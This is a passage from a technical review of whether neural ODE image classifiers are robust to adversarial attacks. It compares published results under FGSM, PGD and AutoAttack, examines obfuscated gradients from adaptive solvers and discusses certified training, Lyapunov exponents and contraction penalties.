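Even with a perfect solver, the theorem would apply only to the ODE block, whereas an attacker changes the input pixels. The classifier after the block is not one-to-one. In the MNIST model, it averages the roughly 169 values in each channel, so many different end states receive the same scores.

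The earlier safety test multiplied the extractor's amplification K₁ by the block's amplification A. With A measured for the block as the solver computes it, and a further factor K₂ for the classifier, a pixel perturbation of length ε changes the scores by at most

K₂ × A × K₁ × ε.

If the feature extractor greatly amplifies input changes, the ODE block can offset this only by contracting strongly. Suppose that a single number describes each image, the extractor multiplies it by 10, and the block halves every distance. An image at 0.10 has the feature 1.0 and the end state 0.5. If the decision boundary is at 0.25, changing the image to 0.04 moves the feature to 0.4 and the end state to 0.2, across the boundary. The block reduces the gap from 0.6 to 0.3 and the two solutions don't cross, yet an input change of 0.06 still changes the label.

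The same calculation applies to an attack of 0.3 per pixel on MNIST, whose Euclidean length is up to 8.4. An extractor that amplifies distances tenfold could turn this into a change of 84 in the features, and a block that preserves distances would leave it at 84. Averaging 169 values shrinks Euclidean distances at least 13-fold, which reduces the change to at most 6.5. If the final linear layer does not stretch distances, the highest score would have to exceed the second-highest by about 9.1 to guarantee that the label stays the same.

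In *Approximation properties of neural ODEs*, De Marinis and colleagues apply a product bound to their MNIST classifier, which has one layer before the ODE block and one after it. They fix the last layer's norm at 1 and the first layer's at a constant of at least 1. The bound for the whole network is then the block's factor, about 105, times the first layer's norm. It can fall below 1 only if the block contracts.

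Yan and colleagues rely on weight decay to keep K₁ small, but it does little to guarantee this in their MNIST model, because group normalisation follows each convolution in the extractor, as it does in f.

The extractor also complicates the comparison with convolutional networks. Yan and colleagues gave both kinds of classifier the same architecture outside the middle block, but they trained each network as a whole, so the two extractors had different weights. A neural ODE classifier could withstand an attack better because its extractor stretches perturbations less, even if its ODE block stretches them more than the convolutional block does. Training both kinds of middle block behind the same fixed extractor would remove this difference.

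## What the attack experiments show

Neural ODEs could still have the lead over convolutional networks that Yan and colleagues measured, even though their explanation for it fails. However, stronger attacks have since reduced the accuracy of neural ODEs trained only on clean images to nearly zero, and the original lead shrinks considerably when the convolutional network is equally deep.

### The original comparison

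Yan and colleagues used three sets of images: MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ten classes from ImageNet, with 3,000 training images and 300 test images per class. On each set they trained a convolutional network, a plain neural ODE classifier and a TisODE. The convolutional network had a residual block in place of the ODE block and about the same number of parameters. They used the same training schedule and weight decay for all models and trained each model three times with different random seeds. They measured accuracy under attack only on images that the model classified correctly when clean, so mistakes on clean images do not lower the score.

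The table gives accuracy in per cent under the strongest PGD attack on each set, with standard deviations over the three runs. All these models were trained on clean images and on copies with added Gaussian noise.

| Images | Budget ε | Convolutional network | Plain neural ODE | TisODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 13.0 ± 0.2 | 13.2 ± 1.0 |
| SVHN | 5/255 | 14.0 ± 0.5 | 27.2 ± 1.4 | 28.2 ± 0.3 |
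| ImageNet subset | 5/255 | 11.2 ± 1.2 | 12.3 ± 0.6 | 14.5 ± 1.1 |

On MNIST and SVHN, the plain neural ODE leads the convolutional network by 13 points, far more than the variation between runs. On the ImageNet subset, it leads by 1.1 points, less than the convolutional network's standard deviation.

TisODE adds 0.2 points on MNIST, 1.0 on SVHN and 2.2 on the ImageNet subset. The first two gains are smaller than the larger of the two models' standard deviations. The third is twice the larger standard deviation, which is only suggestive with three runs per model. Still, TisODE's average is ahead of the plain neural ODE's in all twelve combinations of image set and attack that Yan and colleagues tried, by up to 6.6 points under FGSM. The same trained models produced all the scores on each image set, so the twelve results are not independent, but a small real advantage is plausible. The comparison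 has no model with only one of TisODE's two changes, so the advantage could come from either.

A supplementary experiment on MNIST shows a much larger advantage for TisODE. Yan and colleagues also trained all three models on FGSM examples with ε = 0.3. Under PGD with the same budget, the convolutional network then scored 5.3%, the plain neural ODE 12.3% and TisODE 78.9%. The plain neural ODE and TisODE had both scored 99.1% against FGSM, so the plain model had apparently learned to resist the one-step attack and little else. The argument for the steady-state loss gives no reason to expect a 67-point gap between the two. Training against a one-step attack is known to fail in this way in some runs and not in others, and these scores come without standard deviations. Several more runs and a stronger attack would be needed to tell whether the steady-state loss prevents the failure or TisODE had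 a lucky run.

### Depth, noise and weight decay

The models have equal parameter counts but differ in other ways, including depth, since the ODE block takes ten steps and the residual block takes one. The MNIST comparison of 20 Euler steps with 20 copies of the residual block removes that difference. All four models below were trained on clean images only.

| Attack on MNIST | One residual block | Neural ODE, 10 steps | 20 residual blocks | Neural ODE, 20 steps |
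|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.15 | 63.4 | 83.5 | 81.9 | 87.5 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 24.0 | 42.1 | 49.7 | 53.4 |

The neural ODE's lead fell from 20.1 points to 5.6 at the smaller budget and from 18.1 to 3.7 at the larger one. At ε = 0.3 the chained residual blocks did better than the ten-step neural ODE. Under PGD at ε = 0.2 the 20-step neural ODE still did better than the chained blocks, scoring 11.8% against 4.8%, but both models failed on most images.

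The chained blocks take steps of size 1, so they may merge different states unless L is below 1. They still gained most of the robustness to FGSM that had seemed specific to the neural ODE. Repeated application of the same block is therefore a more likely cause of that robustness than the non-crossing that follows from unique solutions.

Training on noisy images has an even larger effect. On MNIST under FGSM at ε = 0.3, it raised the convolutional network's accuracy from 24.0% to 54.2% and the plain neural ODE's from 42.1% to 71.5%. Both gains exceed the 18-point gap between the two models when trained without noise. On the ImageNet subset under FGSM at 5/255, training with noise reduced the neural ODE's lead from 7.7 points to 1.1, so it gave the convolutional network most of the robustness that the ODE block had seemed to add. On SVHN, the neural ODE led by 24 points with noise and 29 without.

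The effect of weight decay is harder to judge. Yan and colleagues set it to 0.0005 for every model, but shrinking the weights by the same amount can change the models' functions by different amounts. The convolutional network applies the weights of its middle block once at full strength, while the neural ODE applies those of its middle block ten times at a tenth of the strength. A fair comparison would tune weight decay separately for each model and report the best result for both.

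### Re-tests without noisy training images

In 2021 Kang and colleagues tested plain neural ODEs and TisODE again, as baselines for a stabilised model of their own. They trained on images without added noise and solved the equation with a fifth-order Runge–Kutta method instead of Euler's. Some of their models had a small convolutional feature extractor. Others had a much larger one, such as ResNet-18 or EfficientNet, followed by an ODE block with two fully connected layers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

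| Images and attack | Extractor | No ODE block | Plain neural ODE | TisODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD, ε = 0.3 | small | not tested | 0.29 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, ε = 0.1 | small | not tested | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| MNIST, PGD, ε = 0.3 | large, T = 5 | 0.31 | 1.56 | 1.82 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, ε = 0.1 | large, T = 5 | 3.09 | 3.21 | 3.80 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD, ε = 0.1 | large, T = 5 | 2.39 | 3.36 | 6.82 |
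| CIFAR-100, AutoAttack, Euclidean ε = 0.5 | large, T = 10 | 0.00 | 1.33 | 4.06 |

All of these models classified clean images well, with accuracies from 87% to 99.6%. (Kang and colleagues write in their text that every rival model scored below 3% under AutoAttack, but their table gives TisODE 4.06%.)

On MNIST at ε = 0.3, both kinds of neural ODE kept about 13% accuracy in the original experiments but less than 2% here. The missing noise is the most likely reason, although the solver and the network also differ. TisODE is more accurate than the plain neural ODE in five of the six rows, by at most 3.5 points. This agrees with the direction of the original results, but a model that misclassifies at least 93% of images is not robust in any useful sense.

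Even these scores may be too high. The PGD attack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 took 20 steps of size 0.1 with a total budget of 0.1, so a single step could move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the allowed range. Smaller steps would have searched the inside of that range more thoroughly.

The individual attacks in AutoAttack show how much a robustness ranking can depend on the choice of attack. AutoAttack includes two versions of PGD. Under the version that uses the ordinary classification loss, the CIFAR-100 network without an ODE block kept 23.30% accuracy and the plain neural ODE kept 6.75%. Under the other, which uses a loss based on differences between class scores, the network without an ODE block kept 7.33% and the neural ODE kept 22.00%. Few images survived both attacks. Someone who ran only one version could have firmly concluded that neural ODEs are more robust or less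 robust, depending on which version they ran.

Kang and colleagues also found that the final layer can matter more than the ODE block. They replaced the trained final layer with a fixed one whose class directions are as far apart as possible. This raised the plain neural ODE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 12.9% to 47.6% under FGSM and from 7.8% to 14.7% under PGD. In a separate test, the same replacement raised the accuracy of a network with no ODE block from 2.6% to 20.5% under PGD.

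Kang and colleagues' stabilised model scored far higher than the baselines, but not all of those scores held up in later testing. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) examined the version built on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Kang and colleagues had reported 57.76% accuracy under AutoAttack, in an evaluation that included adversarial images made for the underlying network and then shown to the full model. However, AutoAttack returns an image unchanged when it fails, and the underlying network was robust enough that most of the transferred images were clean. Croce and colleagues instead maximised the loss on every image before transferring it. Accuracy fell to 52.2%, below the 53.9% of the underlying network without the ODE block.

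This correction casts less doubt on the baselines' low scores, because a weak attack can only make a score too high. Careless training by researchers proposing a rival method can still make a baseline's score too low. An independent test of TisODE with noisy training images and AutoAttack would settle how much of the original result remains.

### High scores and hidden gradients

One set of results, however, suggests that neural ODEs are robust. In *Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, Chu, Wei and Zhao (2020) trained a neural ODE on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples. It kept 59.06% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255, while three residual networks trained on adversarial examples kept between 41.61% and 44.72%. The neural ODE did better under attack even though its clean accuracy was only 69.94%, some 14 to 16 points below theirs.

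Other scores from the same experiments are too high to be true robust accuracies. On MNIST at ε = 0.5, the neural ODE scored 97.48% under FGSM and 75.23% under PGD. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier must give that grey image a single label, so its true robust accuracy cannot exceed the share of the most common digit, about 11%. A successful perturbation therefore existed for most images, but the attacks missed it. The same limit applies to the FGSM tests at ε = 0.5 by Yan and colleagues, in which TisODE scored 26.5%, or 66.5% after training on FGSM examples.

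On CIFAR-10, the neural ODE's accuracy under FGSM barely changed when the budget rose from 8/255 (60.70%) to 20/255 (60.67%). Chu and colleagues then tried Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's predicted label. It starts from a heavily distorted image that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. With 1,000 queries per image, the attack had almost no effect on MNIST, but Chu and colleagues acknowledge that the neural ODE failed on CIFAR-10.

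*Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation for this pattern. Chu and colleagues used Dopri5, a solver that estimates its own error and adjusts its step size to keep that error within a tolerance. A small change to the pixels then alters the solver's steps as well as the states. If the tolerance is loose, this disturbs the gradient, which becomes a poor guide to how the loss changes nearby. PGD relies on that gradient, so it misses harmful perturbations within the budget and accuracy stays high. Boundary Attack does not use the gradient, so this problem does not affect it. When an attack without gradients succeeds where PGD fails, the model's gradients are probably misleading, because a robust model would resist both attacks.

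Huang and colleagues attacked plain neural ODEs trained on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to ε = 0.031 (about 8/255). With Dopri5 and a tolerance of 0.1, accuracy was 42.69% under 20 steps of PGD and 13.14% under 1,000 steps. Tightening the tolerance to 0.001 lowered these scores to 36.19% and 7.75%. The solver's steps changed during an attack. With the looser tolerance, the solver stopped once between t = 0 and t = 1, and that stop moved from 0.262 to 0.244 over 1,000 iterations of PGD. Models that used Euler's method or a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method with a fixed step of 1 scored 0% under both attacks, although their clean accuracy was about 87%, similar to that of the Dopri5 models.

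The comparison between solvers does not cleanly isolate the solver's effect, because Huang and colleagues trained a separate network with each solver, and a single Euler step of size 1 makes the ODE block an ordinary residual layer. They also trained without weight decay, unlike Yan and colleagues. The fall from 42.69% to 13.14% is better evidence, because only the length of the attack changed. Their gradient-free test covered only a stabilised variant, which fell from 62.35% under PGD to 11.68% under the gradient-free attack. The Boundary Attack result on CIFAR-10 provides some gradient-free evidence for a plain neural ODE with an adaptive solver.

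Adaptive steps cannot explain the original results, since Yan and colleagues used Euler's method with a fixed step. Some of their other scores may still be partly due to weak attacks. When they added random resizing and padding of the input, the convolutional network's accuracy under PGD on MNIST at ε = 0.3 rose from 0.0% to 55.5%, and TisODE's from 13.2% to 66.0%. Croce and colleagues explain that an attack on a randomised model should average its gradients over many random draws, because the gradient for one draw may be misleading for the next. The resizing and padding experiment also did not include a plain neural ODE, so it cannot separate TisODE's contribution from that of the ODE block.

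Chu and colleagues attribute the robustness they measured to a version of the Grönwall bound. They argue that neural ODEs keep a weak form of it and that residual networks lose it because their step size is 1. But residual networks also have such a bound, (1 + hL)^N. The neural ODE bound gives no useful protection in their CIFAR-10 model, which integrates to T = 500, because even with a Lipschitz constant of 0.1 it would allow perturbations to grow by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. Their experiments with smaller steps don't support the explanation either. They trained eleven residual networks with step sizes from 1 down to 10⁻¹⁰ and saw no clear robustness at any of them.

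### Certified accuracy and recent baselines

Attacks give only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A lower bound comes from certified accuracy, which is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and for which a verification tool proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the label.

Adaptive solvers make such proofs difficult because a range of inputs leads to a continuous range of possible step sizes. *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues, 2023) solves this with a method called GAINS. Its solver can only keep its step size or multiply or divide it by a fixed factor, so only finitely many combinations of time and step size can occur. GAINS represents these combinations as a graph, merges all computations that arrive at the same time with the same step size, and passes upper and lower bounds on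 the state along the graph. Merging reduces the work from exponential in T to slightly more than quadratic. The same kind of bounds can also be used in training to penalise the worst outcome that GAINS cannot rule out.

The results for MNIST are averages over three runs on the first 1,000 test images, in per cent:

| Training | Clean | Attack, ε = 0.1 | Certified, ε = 0.1 | Attack, ε = 0.2 | Certified, ε = 0.2 |
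|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8 | 23.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| On adversarial examples | 99.2 | 95.4 | 0.0 | 59.4 | 0.0 |
| GAINS, for ε up to 0.11 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 21.4 | 0.2 |
| GAINS, for ε up to 0.22 | 91.8 | 88.5 | 86.8 | 84.5 | 79.7 |

With standard training, the neural ODE's robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 is at most 0.3%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format, it is at most 0.1% even at ε = 0.1. These models had the same architecture as the ones below them in the table, and non-crossing applies to the exact solutions of all of them, so the large differences in robustness come from training.

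The model trained on adversarial examples kept 95.4% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.1, but its certified accuracy was zero because the bounds were too loose to prove anything. Its true robust accuracy could lie anywhere between 0% and 95.4%. For the GAINS model in the third row, the range is only 89.0% to 91.5%. Obtaining such guarantees lowers clean accuracy, by 7 points for the model with the larger training budget. The experiment shows that a neural ODE can be made robust, but it includes no convolutional network for comparison, so it doesn't show that neural ODEs are easier to make robust than other networks.

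Zeqiri and colleagues also attacked the solver, looking for perturbations that change its sequence of steps. At ε = 0.1, they succeeded on 98.9% of MNIST images for the standard model and 99.3% for the one trained on adversarial examples. This supports the mechanism Huang and colleagues proposed.

More recent work still describes neural ODEs as intrinsically robust. In its experiments, however, *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* found almost no difference between a plain neural ODE and ResNet-18, the residual network that also served as its feature extractor. The averages over five attacks at two budgets each were:

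| Images | ResNet-18 | Plain neural ODE |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 65.61 | 66.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40.26 | 40.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.37 | 17.90 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10.38 | 10.41 |

On SVHN, the lead under PGD falls from 13 points in the original comparison to half a point. The ODE block's smaller share of the parameters may be part of the reason. The block holds about half of all the parameters in the MNIST model of Yan and colleagues, while here it adds 0.2 million to a network of 11.2 million.

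The absolute scores are not very reliable. An undefended ResNet-18 kept 52.48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255 and 51.97% at double the budget, while FGSM, normally the weaker attack, reduced it to 39.66%. In the experiments by Chu and colleagues, PGD at 8/255 reduced an undefended ResNet-50 to 0%. They also ran AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but only on stabilised and adversarially trained models, and the stabilised ones kept less than 7% unless they were also adversarially trained. Among all these studies, only Kang and colleagues applied AutoAttack to a plain neural ODE and to TisODE, which scored 1.33% and 4.06% respectively.

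### Separating crossing from amplification

None of these experiments held the amplification factor fixed while varying whether states can merge. Replacing an ODE block with a convolutional one changes both, along with the depth and, after training, the feature extractor. The experiments therefore cannot show that non-crossing caused a difference in accuracy.

Amplifying distances and merging states are independent properties. As the flow of dz/dt = 5z showed, amplification can be large even when no states merge. Conversely, a residual layer with f(z) = |z| − z returns |z|, which merges 1 with −1 but never increases a distance. Suppose that one class lies between −1 and 1 and the other lies outside. After this layer, a single boundary at 1 separates the classes, and every input is as far from it as it was from the nearer of −1 and 1. No neural ODE on the line can do the same, because its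 flow map is increasing.

An experiment on images could use this kind of folding. The experimenter would train a feature extractor, freeze it, and shift its features so that each channel takes both positive and negative values. One classifier would pass these features straight to an ODE block, while another would first take the absolute value of half the channels, which merges many pairs of states. Taking absolute values never increases a distance, and it leaves small perturbations the same size wherever no feature changes sign. The experimenter would then train both classifiers with a penalty that holds the largest local amplification from the extractor's features to the end state at the same target.

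The comparison should use images that both models classify correctly, matched for the distance between the end state and the decision boundary. The attacks should include AutoAttack and a long gradient-free search, and the solver should take small fixed steps so that the gradients are reliable. If non-crossing protects a classifier, the model without folding should withstand more attacks. If only the amplification relative to that distance matters, the two models should do equally well, and raising the target amplification at the same distance should weaken both.

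## How much trained models stretch nearby inputs, and what limits it

A classifier cannot keep every amplification factor small, because images of different classes may lie close together and still need different labels. Suppose two inputs of different classes start a distance d apart and must end at least m apart. (In this section, d is the distance between inputs, not the distance from an end state to the decision boundary.) The amplification factor for this pair is then at least m/d for any kind of network. For example, if d = 0.5 and m = 5, the factor is at least 10.

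As an input moves in a straight line from the first point to the second, its end state traces a curve at least m long, so somewhere on the line the network stretches very small perturbations by a factor of at least m/d. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) similarly notes that if two training points of different classes are very close, a classifier without training errors must have a large Lipschitz constant near them.

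A steep region harms robustness only if it lies close to the inputs. The same work describes a classifier that switches labels halfway between two points. It is infinitely steep at the switch, yet each point can move almost halfway to the other without changing label.

The ODE block does not have to stretch distances by the whole factor m/d. Even if the block leaves all distances unchanged, a final layer with large weights can stretch them.

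### An upper limit for a trained model

In *Approximation properties of neural ODEs*, De Marinis and colleagues also attacked the small MNIST classifier whose logarithmic-norm bound of about 4.65 permits 105-fold amplification. One linear layer reduces the 784 pixels to 64 features, the ODE block follows dz/dt = σ(Az + b) up to T = 1, and a second linear layer produces ten scores. The classifier's accuracy under FGSM, in per cent, fell quickly:

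| Budget ε | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.7 | 92.1 | 74.7 | 49.5 | 28.7 | 14.3 | 6.2 |

The plain neural ODE of Yan and colleagues, also trained only on clean images, kept an accuracy of 83.5% at ε = 0.15, perhaps because it has convolutional layers.

De Marinis and colleagues trained a model with a four-dimensional state on the two-moons data, which form two interlocking crescents, and it classified every point correctly. Its bound of 8.45 allows the distance between nearby inputs to grow nearly 4,700-fold. They call ordinarily trained neural ODEs "intrinsically expansive", almost the opposite of Yan and colleagues' "intrinsically robust".

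Both figures are upper bounds, because the calculation uses the worst combination of activation slopes, even if no input produces it. Finding how much the flow stretches perturbations of a given input requires following that input's own solution.

### Finite-time Lyapunov exponents

Let J(t) be the Jacobian of f at the state z(t). To first order, a tiny perturbation ξ of the starting state evolves according to

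dξ/dt = J(t) ξ.

Solving this equation for all starting directions at once gives a matrix Y(T), which turns each initial perturbation into the final one. Its largest singular value is the greatest factor by which it lengthens any vector. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent (FTLE) of the input is

λ = (1/T) ln(largest singular value of Y(T)),

so the most sensitive small perturbation grows by a factor of e^(λT). With Euler's method, Y(T) is the product of the matrices I + hJ over all the steps.

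The exponent cannot exceed the largest logarithmic norm, but it may be much smaller, and it depends on T. For the earlier system dx/dt = −x + 10y, dy/dt = −y, the logarithmic norm is 4, while the exponent is 1.3 at T = 1 and −0.54 at T = 10.

The exponent also depends on the input. For the two-basin dynamics dx/dt = 10(x − x³) with T = 1, it is 10 at x = 0, −6.2 at 0.01 and −17.9 at 0.5, so it has a narrow ridge at the boundary between the basins. At 0.01 the flow shrinks infinitesimal perturbations almost 500-fold, yet a perturbation of slightly more than 0.01 in the negative direction sends the input to the other basin. A low exponent at an input therefore does not certify robustness there, because a real attack has a finite size and may cross the boundary.

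### Ridges along the decision boundary

Kuehn and Wöhrer computed these exponents for their two models of the two-moons data, both trained on 4,000 points with a squared-error loss. They integrated both models with Euler steps of 0.1 up to T = 10. In the time-invariant model, a network with two layers of five tanh units computed the velocity. The time-dependent model's five fields had the form tanh(Wz + b), and each applied for two units of time.

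Both models had a ridge of high exponents along the decision boundary, so time-invariance did not remove the strong stretching between the classes. The ridge and the boundary did not match exactly, because the exponent describes only the flow, while the boundary also depends on the final linear layer.

In this one comparison, the models differed at the boundary in the second exponent, which describes the direction of least stretching. It was positive on the time-invariant model's ridge, so small perturbations grew in every direction, but negative on the time-dependent model's ridge, so they grew in one direction and shrank in another.

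Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, also found such ridges in ordinary fully connected networks, which do not guarantee that different inputs stay distinct. Their first data set had 40,000 points in the plane, with a circular boundary between two classes. Adding layers increased the total stretching on the ridge up to a limit, which was higher when the points were denser. Their explanation is that training makes the output change by an amount of order one across the typical gap between neighbouring points of opposite classes. That amount of stretching is the ratio m/d, with m about 1 and d the size of the gap.

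On MNIST, a network of 16 hidden layers with 20 units each reached 98.88% accuracy. Exponents were small or negative in the middle of each digit's cluster and larger between clusters. The network made more errors on test images with larger exponents. When an attack gradually turned a 9 into a 4, the exponent rose as the image approached the boundary and fell after the image crossed it.

The ridges faded as Storm and colleagues made the layers wider. A wide network can spread its inputs over so many dimensions that the final layer can separate them even if the earlier layers do little to pull them apart. The error fell with increasing width even when the hidden weights stayed random and only the output weights were trained. A classifier with a flat map of exponents can therefore still be sensitive to perturbations, because the last layer may do most of the separating.

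Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, work out when a ridge marks the decision boundary. They consider two classes that form equally large, round Gaussian clouds, and measure how sensitive the class score is to the input. For the best possible classifier under squared error, the score is most sensitive at the boundary. For the best possible classifier under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the sensitivity is the same everywhere. The two classifiers have the same boundary, so their labels never differ. Kuehn and Wöhrer trained with squared error, which may have contributed to their ridges.

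Strong stretching inside a network need not affect its decision. In an example by Panahi and colleagues, the hidden state has two components, tanh(x) and tanh(2(x − 1)), and the final layer uses only the first. The hidden state stretches small perturbations by a factor of 1.01 at the decision boundary, x = 0, and by 2.04 at x = 1, where the first component scales them by only 0.42. In an ordinary network that they trained on two moons, 19% of the test points they assessed had stronger hidden stretching than the nearest point on the boundary.

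To first order, the distance from an input to the decision boundary of a two-class model is the absolute value of the score divided by the product of the norm of the final layer's weights and the stretching in the direction that layer uses. An exponent that includes stretching in all directions can therefore exaggerate the risk.

### Contraction and convergence

Reducing the stretching for every pair of inputs takes a condition on how velocities differ between neighbouring states. If the logarithmic norm is at most −c everywhere, with c positive, the earlier bound becomes

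distance at T ≤ e^(−cT) × distance at the start.

Such dynamics are called contracting. With c = 1, every distance shrinks to at most 37% of its original size by T = 1, 0.7% by T = 5 and 0.005% by T = 10. Longer integration therefore strengthens this guarantee but weakens the Grönwall bound.

Contraction also brings different classes closer together, as f(z) = −z did earlier, so the final layer has to amplify the distances that remain. If two inputs start a distance d apart and their scores must differ by m, then with c = 1 and T = 10 the final layer must amplify distances by at least 22,026 × m/d. Contraction helps when it shrinks the perturbations available to an attacker more than it shrinks the distance between classes.

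*Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* raises the related objection that methods in which a single equilibrium attracts every state pull the features of different classes together and shrink the margins between them. In *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization*, Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2025) answer that training uses a finite T and an adjustable rate, so the states need not nearly merge.

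#### Why eventual convergence is not enough

Contraction is stronger than asymptotic stability, which requires nearby solutions to stay close to an equilibrium and eventually converge to it. Zakwan and colleagues point out that solutions that eventually converge can be arbitrarily far apart at a finite time. A larger coefficient in the earlier example shows how:

dx/dt = −x + 1000y, dy/dt = −y

Every solution still tends to the origin, but an initial gap of 1 in y produces a gap of 1000te^(−t) in x. That gap is about 368 at t = 1 and does not fall back below 1 until t is about 9.1. Replacing 1000 with a larger number can make this temporary growth arbitrarily large.

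Some definitions of contraction allow this growth too, because they require only that distances stay below Ce^(−ρt) times their initial size, for some constant C. The example satisfies such a condition with a very large C. Zakwan and colleagues set C = 1, which rules out growth at any time.

### Changing the weights of a trained model

In *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation*, De Marinis and colleagues lower the logarithmic norm of a trained model directly. They look for the smallest change Δ to the weight matrix A that brings the bound down to a chosen value δ:

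max μ(D(A + Δ)) = δ

The maximum is taken over all diagonal matrices D of activation slopes between 0.1 and 1, and the size of Δ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The inner loop of the search fixes the size of Δ and follows a gradient to find the entries that most reduce the excess over δ. The outer loop adjusts the size by a version of Newton's method until no excess remains.

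They then freeze A + Δ and retrain the other parameters. During retraining they hold the norm of the first layer at its previous value and that of the last layer at 1, so that these layers cannot restore the amplification. The procedure takes about twice as long as ordinary training. Finding Δ takes a few seconds for a 64 × 64 matrix and several minutes for a 1,000 × 1,000 one.

The approximation paper lists the resulting MNIST accuracies under FGSM for many values of δ. A selection, in per cent:

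| δ | Largest amplification by the flow | Clean | ε = 0.04 | ε = 0.08 | ε = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 97.7 | 76.1 | 28.8 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 97.7 | 85.8 | 46.2 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 96.8 | 90.1 | 71.6 | 38.4 |
| −0.4 | 0.67 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 73.2 | 45.8 |
| −1 | 0.37 | 93.1 | 84.7 | 67.8 | 41.2 |
| −2 | 0.14 | 90.3 | 81.0 | 64.9 | 41.8 |

The accuracies in the first row are almost the same as the original model's, even though the bound on amplification has fallen from 105 to 7.4. Either the original flow never stretched perturbations by a factor close to 105, or the retrained layers compensated for the change. Robustness improves markedly below δ = 2. At δ = −0.4, the model loses about two points of clean accuracy and gains nearly 40 points at ε = 0.12.

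Tightening the bound beyond that point lowers accuracy at every budget in the table. One would expect this once the flow shrinks the distance between classes as much as it shrinks perturbations, because the last layer's norm is fixed and cannot compensate.

The method also raised accuracy at the largest FGSM budget tested on each of three other data sets, from 10.9% to 44.0% on Fashion-MNIST (ε = 0.06), from 32.1% to 47.3% on CIFAR-10 (ε = 0.006) and from 28.2% to 53.3% on SVHN (ε = 0.012). However, De Marinis and colleagues chose δ separately for each budget by cross-validation, so their headline results combine the best clean accuracy of one model with the best robustness of another. A defender who does not know the attacker's budget has to choose one δ, and each row of the table above shows results for a single δ.

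The attacks were weak. De Marinis and colleagues used only FGSM and its Euclidean counterpart, which each take a single step, and their CIFAR-10 budget was less than a fifth of the usual 8/255. A many-step attack could reduce accuracy substantially below the reported figures, particularly at the larger MNIST budgets.

### Penalising expansion during training

Zakwan and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss instead of altering a finished model. Their general version computes the Jacobian at the states that the training examples pass through and penalises any failure to contract there. It covers only the neighbourhood of those states, and the Jacobian is expensive to compute. For dynamics of the form dz/dt = σ(Wz + b), they therefore derive a condition on the weights alone. With activation slopes between 0.1 and 1, it requires every diagonal weight to satisfy

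0.2 × |Wᵢᵢ| > ρ + S, with Wᵢᵢ negative,

where S is the sum of the absolute values of all other weights in the same row and the same column, and ρ is the desired rate. With ρ = 2 and S = 3, the diagonal weight must lie below −25. Each component of the state then decays so strongly that its interactions with the others cannot make a gap grow. In a convolution, the diagonal weights are the central entries of the filters that connect a channel to itself, so one can compute the penalty from the filters without building the full matrix.

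Their test for contraction requires every eigenvalue of the Jacobian plus its transpose to lie below −ρ. The symmetric part of the Jacobian, which bounds the contraction rate, is half of this sum, so the test guarantees a rate of ρ/2, not ρ as they state.

In the experiments, one convolutional layer preceded the ODE block and one fully connected layer followed it. The block ran to T = 0.1 in ten Euler steps, with ρ = 2. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations over ten random seeds:

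| Images and attack | Ordinary neural ODE | With contraction penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 98 ± 0.3 | 98 ± 0.1 |
| MNIST, FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 42 ± 9 | 68 ± 4 |
| MNIST, PGD, ε = 0.03 | 36 ± 11 | 66 ± 4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, clean | 88 ± 0.1 | 88 ± 0.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 13 ± 1 | 28 ± 2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, PGD, ε = 0.03 | 11 ± 1 | 26 ± 2 |

The gains are large compared with the variation between seeds, and clean accuracy did not fall. Accuracy on MNIST images with mild Gaussian noise also rose from 65% to 94%. But the budget of 0.03 is only a tenth of the 0.3 that Yan and colleagues used on MNIST.

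To check for misleading gradients, Zakwan and colleagues attacked the ordinary model and tested the contracting model on the resulting images. The contracting model kept 89.3% accuracy on these transferred PGD images at ε = 0.03, compared with 64.9% under direct attack. If the penalty had merely hidden the gradients, transferred images would probably have done more damage than direct attacks. The result is reassuring, but they did not report results for AutoAttack or a gradient-free search.

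It is less clear that contraction caused the improvement. A rate of ρ/2 = 1 over a time of 0.1 guarantees only that distances shrink by about 10%. In another test, raising ρ from 0.1 to 15 hardly changed the average accuracy on clean, noisy or FGSM images, although it increased the guaranteed shrinkage from less than 1% to more than 50%. The penalty may help mainly by preventing strong expansion. The layers around the block could also have adjusted to stronger contraction, because their norms were free to change.

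#### Penalising the exponents

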